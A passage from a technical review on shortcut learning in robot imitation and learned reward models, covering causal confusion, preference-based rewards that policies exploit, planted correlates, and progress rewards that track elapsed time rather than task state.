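They also changed the time stamps without adding a pause. On the pick-up task, multiplying them by 1.5 cut successes from 47 to 18, and in every failure the robot pressed early. Multiplying them by 0.5 made the robot do extra repetitions. The effect was weaker on the swinging task.

A policy trained without the time stamps still succeeded only 21 and 14 times when the robot paused, because frames from the pause still took up places in the memory. Adding pauses to the training data didn't help either. On the pick-up task, pauses stopped reducing success, but only because the policy had become worse at counting without pauses.

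Changing the memory worked better. The researchers treated a stretch of time as a single frame if the robot and its surroundings returned to an earlier state without making or breaking any contact. This at least doubled successes under pauses and two other kinds of uneventful interruption, without retraining. However, the detector for these stretches relied on information from the simulator and would be harder to build for a real robot.

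### Causal confusion or distribution shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the failures de Haan and colleagues described are not a causal problem. In those experiments, the imitator could see everything that influenced the expert's action, so there was no hidden confounder. The expert's typical action in a state was the same whether the expert had reached that state naturally or been placed there. Behavioural cloning would therefore learn the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every state and a network able to represent that policy.

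On their account, the trouble comes from feedback, because a small mistake leads the imitator to a state that the expert rarely visited, where it makes more mistakes. If it errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, its total loss over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\varepsilon$. DAgger asks the expert to label the states the imitator reaches, then retrains the imitator on those labels. This can reduce the growth to $T\varepsilon$ when mistakes are easy to recover from. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 10 without DAgger and 0.1 with it.

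Spencer and colleagues also show that a simulator can replace further expert labels if the expert visited often enough each state that the imitator reaches. Their method gives more weight to demonstrations from states the imitator visits frequently. This is a coverage condition, like the one that limits a policy's regret under a learned reward.

In one study, behavioural cloning with more thorough training did much better on standard tasks than in some earlier papers. On the hill-climbing task, where the expert scored −100, the policy scored −105 with the previous action added to its input and −108 without it. On a walking task, adding the previous action lowered the score from 5,349 to 4,451, but results varied widely between runs. So an available shortcut does not always cause a failure.

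Experiments with interaction partly support this diagnosis. In Wen and colleagues' tests, DAgger with 1,000 queries scored 2,170 on a walking task, compared with 592 for plain cloning and 2,428 for the expert. But these results don't rule out a hidden cause, because a fresh expert label both fills a gap in coverage and removes the noise from the recorded action. Swamy and colleagues note that DAgger would solve their wind problem too.

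More recordings without interaction separate the explanations better. They cannot correct the drone's slope of −0.25, but they should help an imitator that sees everything relevant if they cover the right states. On a mug-swapping task, Mark and colleagues found that a policy with a full history caught up with their method as they added demonstrations. Codevilla and colleagues saw more inertia failures with more data. They attribute this to the recordings growing in number faster than in variety. Both results fit Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on coverage.

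Their objection to the word "confounder" seems right, and Swamy and colleagues agree with it, although *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still calls the brake light a confounder. But a policy can rely on a correlate even when there is no hidden cause. Such a policy fails because of distribution shift, and the features it relies on determine which shifts make it fail. Zhang and An's robot paused in the same way whether or not its memory recorded the pause, but it failed only when the pause was recorded. Broader training data may fix the failure, but that doesn't show the policy was using the right feature beforehand.

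### What carries over to reward models

These studies trained policies to imitate, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. They show most clearly that a policy's accuracy on held-out expert data can improve while its behaviour gets worse. Their tests also apply to reward models. Engineers could insert a pause into a recording, or change its time stamps, and check whether the reward changes. This would be especially useful for progress rewards.

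The remedies are harder to transfer to reward models. The version of de Haan and colleagues' method that worked best needs the true reward of each episode. The version that queries an expert has a closer counterpart, which is to train reward models on different subsets of features and ask people to compare the clips on which the models disagree. Unlike REED's three reward models, these would have different inputs, so they would be less likely to share a shortcut. DAgger's counterpart is to collect new preference comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did.

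An imitator's mistakes are visible in its behavior, such as when a car doesn't move or a robot presses a button too soon. A reward model's mistakes are harder to notice because it only produces a score. If it gives a high score to a robot that wipes a table without a rag, someone has to check the table to find out that the score is wrong.

An imitator reaches unfamiliar states by accident, and its training doesn't reward it for finding the states where its predictions are most wrong. Training a policy on a learned reward does favour states where the reward model is wrong, if the errors raise the score. An imitator that makes a mistake in one of 1,000 equally common situations will rarely go wrong, at least until a mistake leads it somewhere new. But if a reward model overrates one of 1,000 possible behaviours by enough to rank it first, a policy that maximises the reward will choose that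 behaviour every time.

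## Do reward models learned from preferences confuse causes with correlates?

They can, even when they predict held-out preferences almost perfectly. Tien and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of the problem, in which a feeding robot moved its spoon behind the patient's head. Their reward models had no predictive training.

### Accurate reward models, failed policies

The main experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. A program then compared every pair of recordings by total true reward. The largest dataset had 52,326 comparisons, but they came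 from only 324 recordings, which limited their variety.

The reward model was a small network. Its inputs were quantities the researchers had chosen, such as joint angles and distance to the target, and included everything needed to compute the true reward. The researchers then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

A bad policy doesn't prove that its reward was wrong, because reinforcement learning can fail with a good reward. Tien and colleagues therefore looked for three things together. The reward model had to predict preferences accurately on new recordings, the policy trained on it had to do badly under the true reward, and the learned reward had to score that policy above one trained on the true reward. All three tasks met these conditions:

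| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward of the first policy | Learned reward of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

HalfCheetah, a running task, shows why the third condition matters. With the full dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward again did badly, but it scored only 191 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 816. The learned reward had ranked the two policies correctly, and the problem was in the policy's training. The researchers think HalfCheetah was an exception because its true reward is simple and depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs.

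Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%. With more comparisons, success rose only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching, although test accuracy improved in both.

### How a small error becomes the goal

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. To find out why, the researchers measured how much the learned reward changed when each input changed slightly. The reward rose slightly with the arm's angular velocity, which correlated weakly with true reward in the recordings.

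A weak dependence can be harmless on the training data and still dominate the reward later. Suppose the learned reward is minus the distance to the target plus 0.01 times the arm's speed. If speeds in the recordings go up to 5, the speed term adds at most 0.05 per step and rarely changes which of two recordings gets the higher reward. A policy that spins the arm at a speed of 100 gains 1 per step, which could easily outweigh the penalty for never reaching the target. The learned reward correctly ranked a recording of a folded arm below one that reached the target, but none of the comparisons included an arm spinning that fast.

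In Itch Scratching, the reward model gave too much weight to the commands for two of the robot's joints, and the policy swung the end of the arm in circles near the itch. As in Feeding, the reward model also rewarded a signed difference in position, although the true reward depends on distance.

### What makes the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the network and the labels. Removing the Reacher inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and velocities, improved the policy greatly, almost in proportion to the number removed. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the main shortcut there was a misuse of a relevant input, the spoon's position.

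Irrelevant inputs can harm a reward model even if nothing links them to the outcome. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) added random numbers to the state in simulated walking, running and balancing tasks, until up to 95% of the inputs were noise. In one running task, 154 of the 171 inputs were noise. With 100 comparisons, the smallest number they tried, the noise input most correlated with the labels would typically have a correlation of nearly 0.3 by chance.

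Their remedy keeps only a fifth of the connections in the network's first layer. During training, it repeatedly removes the weakest connections and adds new ones where they would reduce the error fastest. Applying this method to both the reward model and the policy improved all three preference-learning methods on all five tasks. Results got worse when the noise had the same distribution as the real inputs. These tests provide little evidence about lasting shortcuts, because chance correlations shrink as comparisons accumulate, but a correlate built into the recordings does not.

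Larger reward networks did not reliably help either. They steadily improved the policy only in Feeding with the full dataset. In Reacher, performance first rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards with EPIC, which ignores differences that cannot affect which policy is best. In one comparison, a larger network reduced this distance from 0.233 to 0.210 on the training recordings but increased it from 0.598 to 0.707 on the states that the trained policy visited.

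Label errors had a similar effect. In Feeding, a simulated labeller sometimes chose the worse of two recordings, mostly when they were close in quality. Training on these labels brought the learned reward closer to the true one on the recordings but further from it on the states the policy visited. Under 3% of the labeller's choices were wrong in the datasets the team checked, yet policies did much worse with such labels, while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

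People's mistakes may also depend on what they see in a recording. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulated labellers who err more when two clips look alike, or when the forces at the robot's joints differ greatly between them. In some settings, such errors badly weakened RIME, a leading method for filtering out wrong labels, and methods without a filter did better in most settings. On a walking task, however, RIME coped better with the force-related errors than with random ones. The study didn't test whether the reward models learned shortcuts. But if a labeller consistently favours clips with large joint forces, more labels from them would strengthen the correlation between force and preference. REED's advantage with unreliable labels came from tests with random mistakes and errors on close calls, so it may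 not extend to a consistent bias like this.

### Missing causes and missing concepts

The largest failure in Feeding occurred when the reward model lacked information about the food, which the true reward partly depends on. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. (That is higher than the 60.3% in the main experiment, probably because this comparison used a larger network.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information, to score the policy's behavior.

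When the food was hidden from the reward model, it put more weight on the spoon's position, and on a joint angle and two action components that don't affect the true reward. An encoder that drops a cause could have the same effect on a reward head, although Tien and colleagues removed the inputs by hand.

In Itch Scratching, the reward model failed even with every relevant input, no irrelevant inputs, perfect labels and a larger network. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received the positions and forces needed to work this out, but it didn't learn the rule. When the researchers added an input called "scratched", which recorded whether the robot had just made a valid scratch, performance rose dramatically. The policy's behaviour also stayed closer to the training data. The KL divergence,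 which measures the difference between the two, was 8.6 with the new input and 15.6 without it.

This is good evidence that the right high-level feature can prevent a shortcut. But "scratched" is nearly part of the true reward, and someone who could program that feature would already have solved much of the reward-design problem.

### Planting the correlate

Tien and colleagues found shortcuts that arose from ordinary recordings. Later studies deliberately added a correlate, which makes it easier to tell what the reward model relies on. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a set of six small grid-world tasks built for this purpose.

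In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Successful agents go straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water predicts success, but an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal's position or colour is nearly always the same in training and varies in testing. The researchers also limited low-scoring recordings to 10% of the data, because in practice people avoid collecting damaging failures.

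With standard preference learning, some training runs produced a policy that pursued the goal and others produced one that pursued the correlate, even when only the random seed differed.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used a stronger correlate. Their simulated robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the pushing and placing tasks. The researchers then swapped the colours, so a reward model would judge every pair correctly if it relied only on size and every pair wrongly if it relied only on colour.

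When a Bradley-Terry reward model learned each task separately, using state variables as input, it was at least 98% accurate on all four tasks before the swap. Afterwards, its accuracy was 54.0% for picking, 83.0% for placing, 86.7% for pulling and 98.7% for pushing. With camera images, accuracy after the swap was only 16.7% for picking and 5.3% for pulling, so the model was mostly following colour. The pushing results show that a reward model doesn't always use an available shortcut. The image results suggest that it is more likely to do so when the correlate is easier to read from the input than the cause is.

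More data also helped more on one benchmark than on the other. Confusing Minigrid contains some exceptions to its correlations, and standard learning eventually became reliable on the task where Chen and colleagues increased the data. In Hwang and colleagues' tasks, colour and size always went together, and raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 helped the standard method only slightly.

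Training one reward model on all four cube tasks helped more, because the red cube was the larger one in two tasks and the smaller one in the other two. With image inputs, accuracy after the swap rose from 16.7% to 53.3% for picking and from 5.3% to 58.7% for pulling.

### Asking better questions

If the comparisons don't rule out a shortcut, one remedy is to choose comparisons that do. Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, uses a reward network with a probability distribution over its weights. It selects the recording whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about those weights, then asks a person to place it in a list of recordings sorted from best to worst.

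Sorting produces more training labels from each answer. A person can place a new recording in a ranked list of 30 with about five comparisons, by starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time. Its position then implies how it compares with all 30. If the new recording shows calm water away from the goal, the network gets many examples in which calm water ranks below success. But a single wrong answer can also produce many wrong labels, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to noise.

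The table shows the average true return over five runs. Both methods used the same number of human answers, 300 or 600 depending on the task.

| Task | Planted correlate | Standard learning | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | Calm water | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, moving goal | Goal position | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
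| Fetch a key | Key colour | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | Door position | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

IMPEC had a higher average return in all six tasks, but the difference was small in the last two, and five runs are only modest evidence. In a larger test of 25 runs, it failed twice and standard learning failed six times (p = 0.08). Two other methods that actively choose comparisons but don't build a ranking were mostly no better than standard learning, so actively choosing comparisons does not seem to be enough by itself.

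Standard learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC. Chen and colleagues call this ten times the data, but they count only the 150 comparisons that IMPEC starts with. IMPEC also used 150 answers for sorting, so the reduction in human effort is closer to fivefold.

Tien and colleagues also added new comparisons, starting with a reward model and policy trained on the original recordings. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving ten new recordings of the latest policy, then trained the reward model and policy further. The policy still did badly, and the reward model's test error stayed very low. Christiano and colleagues had found that new comparisons prevented exploitation, but they collected theirs from the start of training. Perhaps a policy and reward model are harder to correct once they have learned a shortcut, though Tien and colleagues describe their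 experiment as preliminary.

They also tried to keep the policy near the training data. They trained a second network to distinguish the original recordings from a policy's behaviour, and used its estimate of the KL divergence between the two as a penalty on the reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. The policy found behaviour that scored well with both networks and did even worse under the true reward. The second network wasn't trained further as the policy changed, so the policy could exploit it too. This doesn't contradict the more successful penalties in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, but it shows that a penalty depends on an accurate estimate of how far the policy has moved.

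*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a more recent proposal, identifies features whose importance is unclear from the teaching data and directs comparisons at them. The method assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so it would never ask about a cause missing from that list.

### Giving reasons and moving the laptop

A person who says why one recording is better gives the reward model more information than a bare choice. Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, turns each recording into a vector $\phi$, the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector $\psi$. The reward is $\phi^\top\theta$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

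$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

For example, if $\psi$ is (1, 0) and $\phi$ is (3, 4), then $\phi_\parallel$ is (3, 0) and $\phi_\perp$ is (0, 4). Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the reward from $\phi_\parallel$ alone. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference in the reward from $\phi_\perp$ between the two recordings, so the stated reason has to account for the preference.

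This version, trained on picking and placing together, was 82.0% accurate for picking after the colour swap, compared with 60.0% for a standard model trained on the same two tasks. It still reached 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. Policies trained on its rewards also succeeded more often in the swapped scenes. However, these policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, so they were less able to find errors in the reward than a policy that explores.

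The loss doesn't guarantee that the part of $\phi$ along "the cube is larger" represents size. The encoder that produces $\phi$ is trainable, and in a single task it could represent colour there instead. Sharing a reason between tasks with opposite colours makes this harder, which may be why the method works. The reasons were also accurate and written by the researchers, whereas other people may give vague or mistaken ones.

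Another option is to change the scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot had to learn a feature that depended on how close its arm was to a laptop, which stood near a cup. When people corrected only the robot's movements, none of the models learned that the laptop was what mattered. After the laptop was moved away from the cup, one model, which represented relations between objects, learned nearly the right feature. In a related test, a model whose input contained too little information about the scene could not learn the feature properly even from edited scenes. An intervention can separate a cause from a correlate only if the reward model's input includes information about both.

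### Would predictive features help?

No published study appears to have added a dynamics objective to a preference-based reward model, planted a correlate in the comparisons and then trained policies on the resulting reward model. Metcalf and colleagues used a dynamics objective but did not plant a correlate, and Tien, Chen, Hwang and their colleagues studied correlates without a dynamics objective.

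The closest study is about rewards learned from video. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary prediction doesn't separate changes that matter to a task from other visual changes. Their system, DiTaR, first trains an encoder to help reconstruct later video when the written instruction is also available, so this encoder should mostly capture what the instruction leaves out. It then removes the instruction and trains a second encoder to supply the information that is now missing. The reward comes from the second encoder's features and is positive when the robot's recent behaviour fits the predicted course of the task better than it did a moment earlier.

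Heavy changes in lighting altered DiTaR's reward by 19% on simulated videos, compared with 39% and 50% for two earlier rewards based on video prediction. Without the separated features, average success on 12 robot-arm tasks fell from 94.3% to 67.2%. These results suggest that prediction can leave a reward sensitive to irrelevant details, and that separating the features helps. But the separation depends on the information in the instructions. If every video labelled "wash the cup" shows the same kitchen, the instruction also helps to predict the kitchen. The study is indirect evidence because it used no preferences, did not deliberately add a correlate to its training data, and also gave its policies the environment's own reward.

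Existing benchmarks give some idea of what a direct test might find. In Reacher, the arm's velocity is irrelevant to reaching the target but essential for predicting where the arm will be next. A dynamics objective would therefore tend to make an encoder keep the feature that led to spinning. In Itch Scratching, whether a scratch was valid doesn't affect any of the other inputs, so predicting the next state doesn't require an encoder to compute the "scratched" feature.

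Feeding is more promising if the input shows the food. A tipped spoon soon empties, and an encoder trained to predict this would have to represent the link between tipping and spilling. Prediction may or may not help in the cube tasks. Size affects how a cube responds to the gripper and colour doesn't, which favours size, but an encoder that predicts image features may also keep colour because it never changes during a recording. Adding REED's prediction task to the reward models in these benchmarks would show which effect is stronger.

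## Do progress rewards follow the task or elapsed time?

Collecting preferences takes people's time, so many robot reward models instead learn to estimate progress from the order of frames in successful recordings. A model trained this way may learn to recognise how much of the task is done, or only how much time has passed. The two estimates match in a smooth demonstration but diverge when a robot stalls, drops something or handles the wrong object, as often happens while a policy is still learning.

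### Learning a reward from the order of frames

The simplest label is a frame's position divided by the length of the recording, so frame 30 of 120 gets 0.25. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, use it to train a network $R$ that takes in all frames so far and a written instruction $z$:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o'_{1:t}, z)^2$$

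The frames $o$ come from a recording that matches the instruction, and the frames $o'$ come from one that doesn't. The second sum trains the network to predict no progress when the recording shows a different task, so a network that only measured elapsed time would have a high loss.

Other methods use only the order of the frames. Rank2Reward, which Zhang and colleagues include in their survey of progress rewards, compares pairs of frames and treats the later one as better. This is preference learning with a Bradley-Terry model, using labels that come from the order of the frames. Ranking doesn't assume that a task advances at a constant speed, but it still assumes that progress never falls.

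A third approach turns distance in an embedding into a reward. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, train an encoder $\phi$ on videos that people recorded from their own viewpoint during everyday activities. The last frame of each clip serves as a goal $g$, and $d(o) = \lVert\phi(o) - \phi(g)\rVert$ is a frame's distance from it. If every step before the goal costs 1, the value of a frame is minus the discounted number of steps remaining. VIP trains $-d$ to behave like this value. For frames before the goal, the loss is

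$$L(\phi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(o_1)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\,1 + \gamma d(o_{t+1}) - d(o_t)}\Big]$$

The first term pulls the opening frame towards the goal. The second pushes each frame about one step further from the goal than the next frame. In the intended solution, $d(o_t) = 1 + \gamma d(o_{t+1})$, so with $\gamma = 0.98$ the last three frames before the goal are at distances of 2.94, 1.98 and 1. (The paper's final formula reverses the signs of both distances in the exponent, which would push later frames away from the goal. The version here follows from the paper's derivation.) To use VIP on a robot, engineers freeze the encoder and supply an image of the finished task. The reward for each step is the decrease in distance to that image.

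VIP scores each image separately, so it can't use the frame count. But one image often doesn't show how far a task has advanced. *ProgressCompass* (2026) describes a robot that must press a button eight times, where progress models gave nearly the same value to every press. When an oracle supplied the missing context, the errors of five models fell by about four fifths, but they fell much less when each model estimated the context itself. A progress reward therefore needs some history, but history also reveals how much time has passed, which is the cue that misled Zhang and An's robots when they paused.

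### Why time is a poor label

A time label keeps rising even when the robot undoes its own work. *UR-VC* describes a recording in which a robot smooths a garment, loses its grip and brings back the wrinkles. The same state also gets different labels in fast and slow recordings, as with the doll recordings described earlier. Since the state can't account for this difference, a model may learn to predict the labels from incidental cues such as texture or the speed of the movements.

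UR-VC corrects the labels by comparing recordings. For each frame, it searches every other recording for the most similar frame, keeps the match if the cosine similarity of their image embeddings is at least 0.90, and averages the labels of the matches. If a frame labelled 0.60 has matches labelled 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, its new label is 0.45. In 150 recordings of people demonstrating cloth folding, the corrected progress fell over the next 1.7 seconds or so for 13.4% of frames, so even competent demonstrations contain many setbacks.

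UR-VC makes modest corrections because it accepts only matches whose labels are within 0.3 of the original. If a robot completely undoes the fold 80% of the way through a recording, the label can drop from 0.8 to no lower than 0.5. The corrected labels had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, so a model that learned only to track elapsed time would still fit them well.

A robot policy trained with the corrected labels succeeded in 142 of 180 attempts (78.9%), compared with 131 of 180 (72.8%) for a policy trained without progress labels. This difference could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show that corrected labels work better than raw ones, because the comparison policy used neither.

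### Testing rewards when time and task separate

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of real attempts with natural failures. It contains 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot. Annotators went through each video frame by frame and marked when the robot met a condition of the task and when that condition stopped holding. Fixed rules then converted these marks into a score for the state of the task. This score falls at least once in more than half of the attempts.

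Four groups of videos each separate the task from a cue that usually accompanies it:

- **Action–Effect:** the robot makes the right motion without the result, for example by wiping with an empty gripper, as in the earlier rag example.
- **Semantic/Ordered Constraint:** the robot handles objects competently but uses the wrong object, destination or order.
- **Persistence/Reversal:** the robot achieves something and then loses it.
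- **Visibility:** the camera doesn't show the evidence needed to judge the attempt.

The team tested 27 evaluators: 19 built for robots, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and a decision model that chooses among fixed answers. They also included two controls, one that reported only the fraction of the video that had elapsed and one that always answered that progress was rising.

The usual metric for progress rewards is value-order correlation (VOC), which Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. It measures how closely the predicted values follow the order of frames in successful videos, where 1 is a perfect match. The table compares VOC with two measures that depend on the state of the task. Endpoint ranking measures how well final scores agree with actual completion among attempts at the same task. Falling F1 combines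 precision, the share of predicted falls that were real, with recall, the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted. All evaluators in the table saw one camera view.

| Evaluator | VOC | Endpoint ranking | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| PRIMO-R1-7B | 0.828 | 0.285 | 0.154 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
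| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

The elapsed-time control scored higher on VOC than every evaluator, even though it didn't use the video. So VOC on successful recordings can't show whether a reward follows the task.

No evaluator reliably detected falls in the task state. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 on falls, with a precision of 0.74 but a recall of only 0.24, so it missed about three quarters of them. Most of the evaluators built for robots instead predicted falls too often. Overall accuracy hides these problems because about nine in ten changes in the task state were rises. The control that always predicted "rising" beat half of the single-camera robot evaluators on the average of rising and falling F1.

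Liang and colleagues also examined attempts in which the task state fell at some point or the task remained unfinished. For nearly two thirds of the evaluators, outputs on most of these attempts correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the task state. This doesn't prove that the evaluators were measuring time, because a score that rises with each purposeful movement would look much the same. Three of the general-purpose models provide some evidence for that alternative, since they predicted more rises when the robot completed an action that didn't advance the task than when nothing happened. Zhang and An could identify elapsed time as the cause of their robots' failures because they manipulated it, whereas the benchmark included no such manipulation.

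The type of failure also matters. General-purpose models noticed dropped objects fairly well, but their recall for objects placed in the wrong location was barely higher than their overall rate of predicting a decline in progress. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like success unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction. Some evaluators also did not penalize visible mistakes. In one attempt, a robot putting books away knocked over the shelf. Five of the nine evaluators whose scores the team plotted reduced the robot's score, while PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended with higher scores than before the accident.

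Judging finished attempts was easier. GPT-6.1 Sol, Flora-Rewarder and the decision model Jev 1.14 each gave the most complete attempt the highest final score in at least three quarters of the tasks where completion varied. Random choice would pick that attempt in fewer than half. Even RoboReward, which had the lowest falling F1 of the robot evaluators, was good at filtering. Complete attempts were about twice as common in the top tenth by its final score as in a random selection.

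These scores are therefore useful for choosing which recordings to keep. Step-by-step policy training is more demanding because the policy can exploit the reward. CriticHack tests this by optimising policies against a frozen reward.

A simpler experiment also shows that a reward model can have a high VOC and still give undeserved credit. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, made 500 simulated videos of a robot moving one of two objects. They paired each video with the correct instruction and with one that named the other object, which the robot never approached. Robometer, which trains on time labels as well as comparisons between attempts, had a VOC of 0.983 with the correct instructions. With the wrong instructions, it predicted rising progress for 76% of the average video. LRM, another reward model, had a lower VOC of 0.828 but falsely predicted progress for only 11%.

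Hu and colleagues' own system uses a general-purpose model to list the events in a video, then checks each event against the images before estimating progress. It reported false progress for 8% of the average video, and using it to revise Robometer's predictions reduced Robometer's false progress from 76% to 9%. The system may use later frames to interpret earlier ones, so it suits recordings better than live control.

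### Teaching a reward to fall

One remedy for training data that contain only rising labels is to create falling ones. ReWiND plays a recording up to a random frame, then runs part of it backwards with decreasing labels. In a 100-frame recording that reverses at frame 60 for 20 frames, the labels rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. If the reversal comes just after the robot grasps a cup, the robot appears to let go.

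Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested this by checking whether the reward model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order on 17 simulated tasks that were new to it. The rank correlation was 0.82 with rewound videos in the training data and 0.56 without them.

ReWiND also limits the model's access to time. Its network needs some information about order to distinguish pushing from pulling, but a position code on every frame would reveal the frame count, so ReWiND puts a code on the first frame only. Adding codes to all frames raised the correlation with time on new demonstrations from 0.79 to 0.85 but lowered the ranking score from 0.82 to 0.71. Because only the position codes differed, this is good evidence that easier access to time can make a progress reward worse. Choosing the version with the higher correlation with time would have meant choosing the worse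 one. However, the comparison used only two videos of each kind per task, and it measured ranking rather than what a policy would learn.

Rewound videos are an imperfect substitute for videos of real failures. Liang and colleagues point out that a real object drop happens forwards in time, so a model trained on rewound videos may learn to recognise reversed playback instead of lost progress. Rewinding also can't produce states that never appeared in the demonstrations, such as a broken cup on the floor.

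Shuffling a video's frames removes their order as a cue to progress. In GVL, a method by Ma, Hejna and colleagues, a general-purpose vision-language model receives 30 frames of a video in random order and estimates how complete the task is in each. The prompt includes the true first frame because many robot videos look equally plausible played backwards. When the frames were in their original order, the model tended to give steadily rising estimates whether or not the attempt succeeded.

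Shuffling the frames produced different patterns for successes and failures. The team classified an attempt as failed when the model's values didn't recover the original order of its frames. This was 71% accurate, compared with 62% when they asked the same model directly whether the attempt had succeeded. The test suits tasks in which success has a single natural order, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that wiping and stirring may not fit.

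The benefit of shuffling may also depend on the model. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro. On RRM-Bench-1K, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash was worse at detecting falling progress with GVL's shuffled frames (F1 of 0.240) than with frames in order (0.305) or compared two at a time (0.329). So hiding the order is not enough for a model to detect lost progress, and it may remove useful evidence about what changed.

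Other researchers label real setbacks. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) asks annotators to mark only the moment when a robot begins to correct a mistake, which is easier to identify than the whole setback. Training combines ordinary progress labels with a preference loss that makes the value at that moment lower than the values before and after it.

*Event2Reward* extends this idea to several kinds of event. Successful recordings without setbacks get time labels. When a recording includes a stall, a loss or a recovery, annotators mark the event and a reference state to compare it with, but they don't estimate a percentage. If the robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the loss for a frame in between is

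$$\ell(t) = \max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(\bar p_a, \bar p_r) + m\big)^2$$

Here $p_t$ is the predicted progress at that frame, $\bar p_a$ and $\bar p_r$ are the predictions before the drop and after the recovery, and $m$ is a margin. If $\bar p_a$ is 0.60, $\bar p_r$ is 0.65 and $m$ is 0.10, any $p_t$ above 0.50 for the dropped cup is penalized.

During policy training, the model adds $\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$ to the environment's reward for success. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if a drop raises predicted progress from 0.60 to 0.62, the added reward is 0.014. If it lowers predicted progress from 0.60 to 0.40, the added reward is −0.204. These additions largely cancel over an episode, so a poor progress estimate mainly slows learning and doesn't change which behaviour is best in the long run.

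The Event2Reward team tested the labels by training several reward models from the same starting checkpoint and then training policies on each. Average success over the course of policy training on four simulated tasks was:

- 19.6% with time labels only;
- 19.4% with time labels and preferences between whole attempts;
- 36.7% with time labels and event relations.

Repeating the last condition with the event loss switched off gave 19.1%, so the improvement didn't come only from a different mix of recordings. Preferences between whole attempts probably helped less because they don't show when progress was lost.

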